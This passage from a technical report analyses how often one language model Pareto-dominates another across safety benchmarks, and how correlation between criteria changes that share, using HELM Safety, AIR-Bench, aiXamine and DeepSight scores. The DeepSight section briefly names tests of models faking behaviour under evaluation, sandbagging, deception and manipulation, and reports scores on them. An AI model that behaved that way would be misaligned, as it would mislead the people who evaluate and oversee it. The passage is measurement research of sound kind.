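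Ilienko and Jin study how many rivals dominate each dominated model. At the $2\log_2 n$ threshold, a dominated model almost always has exactly one dominator. As criteria are added, the average numbers of models with two, three and four dominators all go to zero at the same threshold, near $e\log n - \tfrac12\log\log n$, or about 19.8 criteria for 2,148 models.

Their integral suggests why. A model with several dominators near that threshold typically scores so poorly throughout that a random rival has roughly a 1 in $n$ chance of beating it on every criterion. Such models become rare, but once one is in the set, whether it has two dominators or five is a matter of chance, and the averages differ only by constant factors.

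### A given model is safe from dominance much sooner

The probability that a particular model is undominated differs from the probability that the whole set has no dominated models. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that, for scores without ties, the probability for a particular model switches from near 0 to near 1 around $k = \log n$, which is only about 35 percent of $2\log_2 n$.

Let $u_i$ be the share of the population that scores higher than a given model on criterion $i$. Another model drawn at random dominates it with probability $x = u_1 u_2 \cdots u_k$. Each $-\log u_i$ averages 1, so on a long suite $x$ is typically near $e^{-k}$. In a set of $n$ models, the given model is probably undominated once $ne^{-k}$ is small, which happens when $k$ is well above $\log n$.

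The average of $x$ over all models is $2^{-k}$, much larger than $e^{-k}$, because a few models score low on almost every criterion and are very easy to dominate. Because of these weak models, and because a large set has so many chances for one model to dominate another, some models are still dominated at values of $k$ well above the point where a typical model no longer is.

For 2,148 models, $\log n$ is 7.7. By the exact sum, a given model is undominated with probability 44 percent on eight independent criteria and 56 percent on nine. At 15 criteria the probability is 97 percent, though about 74 of the 2,148 models are still dominated on average. Nearly every developer could then truthfully advertise that no other model dominates its own.

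Ties raise the lower threshold. Jacobovic and Zuk show that it becomes $\log n$ divided by a factor that depends on the distribution of scores. For pass/fail criteria, the threshold is about $2.9\log n$ if half of all models pass each criterion and about $20\log n$ if 95 percent do. Their theorem is about strong maxima, but their simulations suggest that the transition for undominated models occurs at the same threshold when the pass rate is 50 percent.

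### How much the number varies

The averages don't show how much the number of dominated models in any one set differs from its mean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate this for suites whose length is a fixed multiple of $\log n$.

Up to about $2.315\log n$ criteria, the number of dominated models, once centred and rescaled, follows a normal distribution in the limit. Between $2.315\log n$ and $2.462\log n$, it follows a stable distribution with a heavier upper tail, because rare models dominate unusually many others and the presence or absence of one such model can noticeably shift the total. Past $2.462\log n$, the distribution is normal again, because the ordinary randomness in which models end up dominated outweighs the effect of the exceptional ones. At $2\log_2 n$, or about $2.885\log n$, the limit becomes Poisson, and beyond that no dominated models remain in the limit.

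The heavy-tailed band is mostly of mathematical interest. For 2,148 models it contains only one whole number of criteria, 18, and for 14 or 81 models it contains none. The more useful result is that from about $2.47\log n$ criteria upwards, the variance of the number of dominated models is close to its mean. A tester who expects 16 dominated models in that range could easily find 12 or 20.

### A check against the Open LLM Leaderboard

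The Open LLM Leaderboard, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, is large enough to test the exact sum. Javaloy and colleagues took 2,148 language models from it and compared them on seven criteria. Six are performance benchmarks (IFEval, BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro), which together test instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The seventh is carbon emissions, where lower is better. None of these criteria measures safety, so the data can test the arithmetic of dominance but not any claim about safe models.

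The 487 undominated models make up 23 percent of the total. If the seven criteria were independent, the exact sum would give about 660, or 31 percent, and the logarithmic approximation would give 283.

Bai, Devroye and colleagues give the correction terms that the approximation leaves out. For this leaderboard they are 128, 143, 68, 29, 8 and 1. Together they are larger than the main term of 283, and adding them raises the expected number of undominated models to 660. The leaderboard has fewer undominated models than that but many more than 283, so anyone who used the approximation might wrongly conclude that the criteria conflict strongly.

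The observed figure lies between the predictions for six independent criteria (415) and seven (660). That is surprisingly close to independence, since a model that does well on one of the suite's six performance benchmarks should tend to do well on the others. The carbon criterion probably explains much of this. Larger models tend to score better and emit more, so a small model can stay undominated however badly it performs. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has an average performance score of only 6 percent but is undominated because it has the lowest emissions of all. The best performer emits 13 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

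Chen and colleagues show how strong this effect can be when all the criteria trade off against each other. They draw points at random from a region where the scores can't add up to more than a fixed total, so a high score on one criterion leaves less room for the rest. With six such criteria, 863 of 1,000 points are undominated on average, compared with about 270 for six independent criteria. On the leaderboard, the performance benchmarks seem to reduce the number of undominated models, while the cost criterion seems to raise it.

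Chance could also explain some of the shortfall from 660 to 487. Bai and colleagues proved in 1998 that for a fixed number of criteria, the variance of the number of undominated items exceeds its mean in very large sets. If that already holds at this size, the standard deviation is at least 26 models and possibly much more. The entries also aren't a random sample of separate models, since many are probably variants of the same few base models. We can't separate these effects using the total of 487 alone, because very different patterns of correlation could produce the same number.

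## How correlation between criteria slows the fall

The halving rule assumes that a model's win on one criterion doesn't help predict whether it wins on the next, but on real safety tests it usually helps somewhat. For two criteria, the right measure of this is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Two criteria *agree* on a pair of models if the same model scores higher on both, and *disagree* if each model scores higher on one. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs on which the criteria agree minus the share on which they disagree. It equals 1 if both criteria rank the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

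Without ties, the two shares add up to 1, so the criteria agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs. Agreement on a pair means that one model wins both criteria, so this is also the comparable share:

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

In the invented table, refusing and honesty agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so $\tau = 4/6$. The formula then gives 5/6, the share of pairs on which they agree.

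### Three criteria, and a ceiling for any number

Three criteria have an equally exact formula. For any pair of models, either all three criteria agree, or two of them agree against the third. So the number of agreeing pairs of criteria is three if the models are comparable and one if they aren't. If $P$ is the comparable share, the average number is $3P + (1-P) = 1 + 2P$. It is also the sum of the three values of $(1+\tau)/2$. Setting the two equal gives

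$$P = \frac{1+\tau_{12}+\tau_{13}+\tau_{23}}{4}$$

For refusing, honesty and the jailbreak scores added later, the three values of $\tau$ are 2/3, 0 and −1/3. The formula therefore gives dominance in one third of the pairs, or two of the six. This matches the scores, since A dominates B and C on those criteria and no other pair shows dominance.

With four or more criteria, pairwise correlations no longer determine what share of model pairs are comparable. For example, one model in every pair might win on three criteria and lose on the fourth, with each criterion being the exception equally often. Any two criteria then agree on exactly half the pairs, so every $\tau$ is zero, as it would be under independence. Yet no pair is comparable, whereas independence would make one pair in eight comparable.

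Pairwise correlations still limit the share of model pairs that are comparable. One model can dominate another only if every two criteria rank them in the same order, so the comparable share is at most $(1+\tau)/2$ for the two criteria with the lowest $\tau$. If the lowest $\tau$ is −0.5, at most a quarter of the pairs are comparable, however well the other criteria agree.

Agreement between criteria also sets a minimum share of comparable pairs. Two models are incomparable only if at least one criterion ranks them differently from the first, so the share of incomparable pairs can't exceed the sum of the shares on which each criterion disagrees with the first. If nine criteria each disagree with a tenth on 2 percent of pairs, at most 18 percent of pairs are incomparable, and at least 82 percent are comparable on all ten.

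### Normally distributed scores

Papers on safety tests more often report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\rho$. To use it, we need to assume a distribution for the scores, and a jointly normal one is convenient. If we subtract B's score from A's on each criterion, the differences are also jointly normal, with the same correlations as the scores. They average zero because both models come from the same population. A dominates B if all the differences are positive.

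Statisticians call the chance of this an orthant probability, after the region of space in which every coordinate is positive. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, list the classical results, which they need for a question about polynomials. Sheppard found the formula for two variables and David the one for three. B has the same chance of dominating A, so doubling gives the comparable share. For two criteria it is

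$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and for three it is

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho_{12}+\arcsin\rho_{13}+\arcsin\rho_{23}}{2\pi}$$

Setting Sheppard's result for two criteria equal to $(1+\tau)/2$ gives $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$ for normal scores, and substituting this into the exact formula for three criteria gives David's formula. A $\rho$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $\tau$ of only 1/3, so the two kinds of correlation aren't interchangeable.

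Pinasco and colleagues write that no closed formula is known for four or more variables. The four-variable expression in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) still contains an integral.

Higher correlation makes dominance more likely for any number of criteria, though. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (Palaisti, 2026) proves that the chance of all the borrowers in a loan portfolio defaulting together rises strictly with the correlation between them. If "borrower $i$ defaults" is replaced with "A wins criterion $i$" and the default probability is set to one half, this is the chance that A dominates B. The proof uses an identity of Plackett's, which shows that raising the correlation between any two of the variables raises this chance.

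### When every correlation is one half

Suppose a model's score on each criterion is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all criteria, and a part specific to that criterion. If the general part and all the specific parts are independent draws from one distribution, half the variance of each score is shared, so any two criteria have a correlation of 1/2.

Let $G$ be A's lead over B in the general part, and $S_i$ its lead in the specific part of criterion $i$. A wins criterion $i$ if $G + S_i > 0$, or equivalently if $S_i > -G$. A therefore dominates B if $-G$ is smaller than all of $S_1, \dots, S_k$. A lead is as likely to be negative as positive, so $-G$ has the same distribution as each $S_i$. We now have $k+1$ independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. A dominates B with probability $1/(k+1)$, and the pair is comparable with probability

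$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

With nine correlated criteria, the chance that one of two models dominates the other is 20 percent, compared with 0.4 percent when the criteria are independent. The argument holds for any continuous distribution of scores, not just the normal.

Correlation also changes the shape of the fall. If two models are comparable on nine independent criteria, they have a 1/2 chance of remaining comparable when a tenth is added. If the criteria instead have pairwise correlations of one half, the chance is 10/11.

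This is consistent with the earlier result for two particular models, where the chance fell geometrically, because that result held A's chance $p$ of winning each criterion fixed, whereas here $p$ varies from pair to pair. Given $G$, A wins each criterion independently with probability $p$, and in this model $p$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Closely matched pairs soon become incomparable as criteria are added, but lopsided pairs, with $p$ near 0 or 1, stay comparable through many more criteria and make up nearly all the comparable pairs on a long suite.

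### From halving to a power law

The same model works for any positive correlation $\rho$ that is the same between all criteria. We only need to change how much of the variance is shared. Averaging over the general lead gives an identity that Pinasco and colleagues take from an older paper by Steck. After doubling, it reads

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(Z\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

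where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ its distribution function. At $\rho = 1/2$ the square root is 1 and $\Phi(Z)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, which gives $2/(k+1)$ again.

Pinasco and colleagues prove that for large $k$ this falls like

$$k^{-(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from. Scale A's leads so that they have variance 1. The general lead then has standard deviation $\sqrt\rho$ and each specific lead $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Among $k$ specific leads, the worst is typically near $-\sqrt{2(1-\rho)\log k}$, and the general lead has to make up for it. A normal variable exceeds $x$ standard deviations with probability of roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$. Here $x^2/2$ is $\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\log k$, which gives the power law.

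When criteria are independent, adding a fixed number of them halves the comparable share, but when they are positively correlated, halving it requires multiplying the number of criteria by a fixed factor. That factor is 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 16 at a correlation of 0.8, where the exponent is 1/4.

The table gives the share of model pairs that are comparable for suites of realistic length. The entries for correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 with five or more criteria come from integrating Steck's identity numerically for this report.

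| Correlation between all criteria | 3 criteria | 5 criteria | 9 criteria | 13 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.3% | 0.39% | 0.024% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 15% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 58% | 48% | 42% |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which most people would call weak, makes comparable pairs 12 times as common as they would be with uncorrelated criteria when there are nine criteria, and about 80 times as common when there are thirteen. The power law is inaccurate for suites this short if the correlation is low. At 0.2 its exponent is 4, so doubling the number of criteria in a very long suite divides the share of comparable pairs by 16, but going from five criteria to nine divides it by only about 3.

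Correlations between real criteria vary, and their average alone doesn't determine the share of model pairs that are comparable. For example, nine criteria might form three groups of three, identical within each group and independent between groups. Nine of the 36 correlations are then 1 and the rest are 0, for an average of 0.25. The nine criteria act as three independent ones, so 25 percent of pairs are comparable. If all 36 correlations were 0.25, the share would be 6.5 percent.

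### Negative correlation

Comparable pairs are rarer when criteria are negatively correlated than when they are independent. For two criteria with normally distributed scores, a third of pairs are comparable at a correlation of −0.5, compared with half under independence. At −1 no pairs are comparable, because the model that scores higher on one criterion always scores lower on the other.

The criteria in a long list can't all be strongly opposed to one another. If a second and a third criterion both reverse the order of the first, they must agree with each other. If every pair of $k$ criteria has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than $-1/(k-1)$, since the sum of the standardized scores would then have a negative variance. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) gives an orthant formula that covers negative correlations down to this limit.

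When every pair of criteria has the most negative correlation they can all share, model A's leads over model B always add up to zero (with scores scaled to equal variance), so they can't all be positive and no pair of models is comparable. This limit is −0.5 for three criteria and −0.125 for nine. Someone reading a table of test correlations would probably dismiss −0.125 as noise, even though no model could dominate another if that correlation held between all nine criteria.

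### The effective number of criteria

It is useful to have one figure that expresses how far a suite departs from independence. The *effective number of criteria* is the number of independent, tie-free criteria that would give the same comparable share. If the share is $P$, setting $P = 2^{1-k}$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k_{\text{eff}} = 1 - \log_2 P$$

When all correlations are one half, the effective number of independent criteria is $\log_2(k+1)$, where $k$ is the actual number. Nine such criteria are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and it would take 99 to double that to 6.6. Nine criteria are equivalent to 5.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, and to 2.1 at a correlation of 0.8. Under negative correlation, the effective number can exceed the actual number, and it is infinite if no model dominates another.

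The figure is calculated from the comparable share alone, so anything that changes the share also changes the figure. Ties lower it even when the criteria are independent. For the earlier suite of ten pass/fail criteria with a 50 percent pass rate, it is only about 4.2. It also depends on which models are in the set, because a few models that are bad at everything add many comparable pairs.

The effective number of criteria does not predict how much a further criterion would reduce the share of comparable pairs. Three independent criteria and seven criteria with correlations of one half both have an effective number of exactly 3, since each suite leaves a quarter of pairs comparable. Adding another independent criterion to the three cuts that share to 12.5 percent, while adding another criterion with the same correlation to the seven cuts it only to 22 percent.

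### A general tendency to refuse

Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that is quick to refuse will do well on all of them but badly on tests that penalize needless refusals. One trait can therefore produce strong positive correlations between some criteria and strong negative correlations between others.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this correlation on eight safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 language models and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They then looked for common factors behind the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness,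 truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models on answering harmless requests that look harmful. If the abilities are roughly normally distributed, using the two harm tests alone would leave about 85 percent of model pairs comparable. Using HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would leave only 22 to 27 percent comparable, and adding more tests to those two could not raise that share.

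All three tests together would leave about 17 percent of model pairs ordered, an effective number of 3.6. These three criteria therefore order fewer pairs than three unrelated ones would, even though two of them are near duplicates. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the factors, so adding a test of truthfulness alone should roughly halve the share again.

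### General capability

More capable models may also do better on safety tests because they understand the questions better. The best-known test of this idea is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They scored the capability of several dozen models along the direction in which results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks varied most, then correlated those scores with results on safety benchmarks. For chat models, they found the following:

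| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
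| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Capability can also make models comparable or incomparable, depending on which tests are chosen. If ETHICS and TruthfulQA had only capability in common, they would correlate at about 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66, and 73 percent of pairs of models would be comparable on the two. On the same assumption, ETHICS and the sycophancy test would correlate at −0.55, and 31 percent of pairs would be comparable. When a larger model dominates a smaller one on tests like ETHICS and TruthfulQA, the result may show little more than the difference in size.

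The models in that study are now several generations old, and later findings are less clear-cut. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models behave unsafely when acting as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, where users vote on answers.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation between safety and capability scores depends on how the safety test is scored. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that models correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

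Wang and colleagues also compared agent-safety benchmarks with each other on 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22. If three criteria all correlated at that level, one model would beat the other on all three in 36 percent of pairs, only somewhat more than the 25 percent expected if the criteria were independent. These correlations are uncertain because they come from so few models. One was −0.64 among seven models but +0.02 among all 18.

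*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these later studies, covering 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often rank models quite differently, while capability benchmarks correlated about as strongly across concepts as within them. So capability acts like one shared factor, but safety mostly doesn't. Exceptions included accuracy on the bias test BBQ, which correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks with a similar design also sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks on the same subject, so two criteria can agree on a pair of models partly because both are measured by, say, multiple-choice tests.

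All this suggests that a tester can't assume high correlations just because every criterion has "safety" in its name.

### Trade-offs across nine kinds of test

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest set of correlations for one suite. It covers 46 tests on 121 language models, from systems with under a billion parameters to GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and averages the results into nine scores, which it calls services. Higher is better on all of them, so a high over-refusal score means that a model refuses *few* harmless requests. The last column below is this report's conversion of each correlation, using the formula for two normal criteria.

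| Two services | Correlation | Comparable share on those two |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to altered prompts and to unfamiliar styles of text | 0.75 | 77% |
| Avoiding false statements and writing secure code | 0.73 | 76% |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 62% |
| Over-refusal and safety alignment | −0.22 | 43% |
| Over-refusal and jailbreak robustness | −0.39 | 37% |

The correlation of −0.39 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to −0.20, so the ceiling it sets for the whole suite lies between 32 and 44 percent. Deniz and colleagues describe the relationship as a "safety tax", meaning that models that get better at refusing harmful content get worse at answering harmless prompts. The data compare different models, though, and don't follow one model as its training changes. A correlation of this size also allows many exceptions. It is much weaker than the −0.67 to −0.77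 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, probably in part because jailbreak robustness measures resistance to tricks as well as willingness to refuse.

Privacy was nearly unrelated to the other eight services. Its correlations with them averaged 0.13 in absolute value, six were not statistically significant, and only the one with safety alignment was substantial. Adding a criterion like this makes dominance rarer by almost as much as the halving rule predicts. If privacy were fully independent of over-refusal and jailbreak robustness, adding it would cut the share of model pairs that are comparable on those two from 37 to 19 percent.

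The effect shows up when developers release new models. Deniz and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The newer model had the higher overall score in five families, but a lower privacy score in four of those five. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine services, so each of these four models must have improved on something else and is therefore incomparable with its predecessor.

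Correlation between criteria also depends on the range of models compared. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 to 73.4 as models grew from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, and then by only about 3 more points up to 27 billion. Very small models tend to be worse on all criteria, which creates positive correlation. A panel of only leading models would lack this source of correlation and would probably have a smaller share of comparable pairs.

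### Unit tests as the opposite extreme

Criteria can also agree so closely that, when results differ, dominance nearly always orders at least one pair. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train language models to write code. A model attempts each problem eight times, and the researchers run every attempt through the problem's unit tests, small automatic checks that a program passes or fails. The training method learns only from pairs in which one attempt dominates the other, so it learns nothing from a set of eight attempts that contains no such pair.

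In many groups, no attempt dominated another, but almost always because all eight attempts had identical results. Groups in which the results differed but no attempt dominated another made up at most about 1 percent of all groups, on every set of coding problems and at every stage of training. On two of the three problem sets, APPS and AceCode, between 14 and 23 percent of groups contained both a dominance relation and a pair of incomparable attempts, each of which passed a test the other failed.

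The 1 percent is the share of groups with no comparable pair, so it doesn't imply that 99 percent of pairs are comparable. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, and one comparable pair is enough to keep a group out of the 1 percent. Ties also make pairs more likely to be comparable. On MBPP, a set of problems with three tests each, most pairs would be comparable even if the tests were independent and half the attempts passed each one, so a low figure there is unsurprising. A low figure is better evidence of correlation when there are more tests, because with 20 independent tests and the same pass rate, more than 80 percent of groups would have no comparable pair.

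Unit tests for one problem are strongly correlated because they all check the same program. A program that doesn't compile fails every test, while a correct one passes them all and so dominates any program that fails at least one. The comparison is also between one model's responses to a single problem, not between different models. Safety criteria such as privacy and jailbreak robustness have no comparable shared cause of success or failure, so the correlation among unit tests is no reason to expect a similarly strong one among safety criteria.

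## Counting comparable pairs in published safety evaluations

A reader can test the halving rule on any published table that scores several models on several criteria. After reversing the columns in which lower is safer, the reader counts the comparable pairs, in which one model dominates the other, and checks their share of all pairs against $2^{1-k}$, the expected value for $k$ independent criteria.

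Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick are incomparable on the five tests of HELM Safety, the Stanford suite whose scores the Future of Life Institute reproduced, because each model beats the other on at least one test. Claude leads by 0.92 to 0.66 on HarmBench, 1.00 to 0.99 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.99 to 0.93 on BBQ, while Llama leads by 0.97 to 0.96 on XSTest. Both score 0.98 on AnthropicRedTeam.

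### The first HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) was an early attempt to score models on more than accuracy. It compared 30 models on 16 core tasks using seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Not all of these concern safety, but the paper reports how they correlate, which very few evaluations did at the time. If the metrics were independent, about seven of the 435 pairs of models would be comparable.

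Accuracy, robustness and fairness were so strongly correlated that they behaved almost like one criterion. The paper attributes this partly to how it measured them, since its fairness score depends on how well a model does the task.

Models with better fairness scores tended to have worse gender bias. With both metrics scored so that higher is better, their correlation averaged below −0.5. By the formula for two normal criteria, at most about a third of model pairs could then be comparable on a typical task, regardless of the other five metrics.

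Calibration's relationship with accuracy was less consistent. On OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense questions, more accurate models were also better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, another common-sense test, more accurate models had higher calibration error, with a correlation above 0.85. By the same formula, accuracy and calibration would leave roughly 80 percent of pairs comparable on OpenBookQA and no more than 18 percent on HellaSwag. Both tasks use the same two metrics, so knowing the criteria isn't enough to predict how many pairs will be comparable.

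Toxicity had almost no correlation with the other measures because nearly all models had toxicity rates close to zero, but it could still separate models. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased, while davinci, an early OpenAI model, was one of the less toxic but among the four most gender-biased.

### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety*, a later suite by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, covers safety alone and combines five existing tests. HarmBench contains requests for help with harms such as harassment and chemical weapons. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, and AnthropicRedTeam consists of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model. XSTest mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with harmful ones that sound innocent. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether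 a model relies on stereotypes. Two AI models grade the answers on every test except BBQ, where answers are either right or wrong.

These are the scores from the October 2025 release, version 1.16.0. Higher is safer.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
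| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Five of the 15 pairs are comparable. GPT-5 dominates Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-4 and R1, though it ties with each of them on one test, as the discussion of rounding showed. In the other two pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Grok-4 on all five tests.

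Five independent criteria would give 0.94 comparable pairs on average. Ties explain a little of the gap between that average and the five pairs observed. If the criteria were independent but models tied as often as they do in this table, the average would rise to 1.45. The rest of the gap must come from correlation or luck.

HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while every score on the other four tests is at least 0.92. Yet the small differences on those four tests are the main reason that some pairs of models are not comparable. If HarmBench were the only test, every pair would be comparable.

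Newer results are mostly published as averages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts mean HELM Safety scores for later models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and finds that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98. A model with a lower average can't dominate one with a higher average, but the averages don't show whether the higher-scoring model dominates.

The next release, version 1.17.0, has better data for counting pairs. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page provides the graded answers of 81 models to each of 400 prompts, and its *XSTest* and *BBQ* pages provide graded answers for those two tests. The 81 models form 3,240 pairs, over 200 times as many as in the table above. All three pages mark their test as saturated, so the results for many of those pairs would probably depend on a handful of prompts.

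### AIR-Bench

AIR-Bench is a similar but much larger test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) describes it as 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. An AI judge gives full marks for a safe response, half marks for an ambiguous one and nothing for a harmful one. The Future of Life Institute reports results for eight models in four broad areas of risk.

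| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
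| Grok-4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Of the 28 pairs, 23 are comparable, whereas four independent criteria would give 3.5 on average. The models can almost be ranked in a single order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each dominate all six others, and Qwen3 dominates every model below it in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Four of the five incomparable pairs are incomparable only because of their scores on system and operational risks. Grok-4, for example, trails GLM-4.5-Air by 11 to 29 points in three areas but leads 0.30 to 0.29 in this one. Without that area, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick would be the only incomparable pair of the 28.

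Six models appear in both HELM tables, so each has nine scores. If the criteria were independent, the expected number of comparable pairs would be 0.06 out of 15, so a tester would usually find none. But all five pairs that are comparable on the HELM Safety scores remain comparable when the four AIR-Bench scores are added. Each of those pairs would have had a 1 in 16 chance of staying comparable if the four added criteria were independent and had no ties.

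### DeepSight

*DeepSight*, a toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different result with the same number of criteria. It scores 14 models on nine tests of "frontier risks". One tests whether models behave differently when they are being evaluated, and another tests whether they hide their abilities. Three measure honesty (MASK, DeceptionBench and BeHonest), and the rest cover manipulation, reasoning under pressure (RUP), autonomous AI research (AIRD) and hazardous knowledge (WMDP).

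Only two of the 91 pairs are comparable. GPT-4o dominates Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller model from Google, and Llama-3.3-70B dominates InternLM3-8B. These are the four models' safety rates, in percent.

| Test | GPT-4o | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | InternLM3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation faking | 96.17 | 88.18 | 99.68 | 96.49 |
| Sandbagging | 79.58 | 76.17 | 63.17 | 57.33 |
| Manipulation | 33.33 | 30.00 | 32.22 | 28.89 |
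| MASK | 42.68 | 40.75 | 46.18 | 39.26 |
| DeceptionBench | 75.56 | 65.56 | 75.56 | 70.00 |
| BeHonest | 71.71 | 47.62 | 61.80 | 61.61 |
| RUP | 96.88 | 96.88 | 93.75 | 90.63 |
| AIRD | 100.00 | 94.00 | 98.00 | 94.00 |
| WMDP | 66.89 | 60.78 | 61.35 | 56.75 |

Llama dominates InternLM3, winning all nine tests, though by only 0.19 points on BeHonest. GPT-4o dominates Gemma, winning eight tests and tying on the ninth. The other 12 models are undominated. GPT-4o falls one test short of dominating each of six more models.

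If the nine criteria were independent, we would expect 0.36 comparable pairs on average, or 0.46 with as many ties as this table has. The table has two comparable pairs, but independent criteria would produce two or more about 8 percent of the time, treating the count as roughly Poisson. So the nine criteria could well be independent, or close to it.

Zhang and colleagues noticed the same pattern. They call safety advantages "non-transferable" because a model that leads on one test is often poor on another. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the highest average of the 14 models but ties for the lowest score on manipulation, 1.11 percent. DeepSeek-R1 has the best score on sandbagging and the worst on both AIRD and WMDP. Zhang and colleagues also write that no model leads on more than two tests. This is true only if ties don't count, because GPT-4o leads outright on two tests and ties for first on two more.

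The low count can't be due only to harder tests. AIRD and evaluation faking are nearly saturated, with average scores of 96.7 and 95.0 percent, while the average on manipulation is 18.8 percent. Scores vary between models on all three, and the ranking changes from test to test. This may be partly because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, did much worse than others on manipulation (11.6 percent versus about 30 percent) but had no such disadvantage on evaluation faking. Two of the three reasoning models tied for first place on DeceptionBench.

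### Four tests of AI agents

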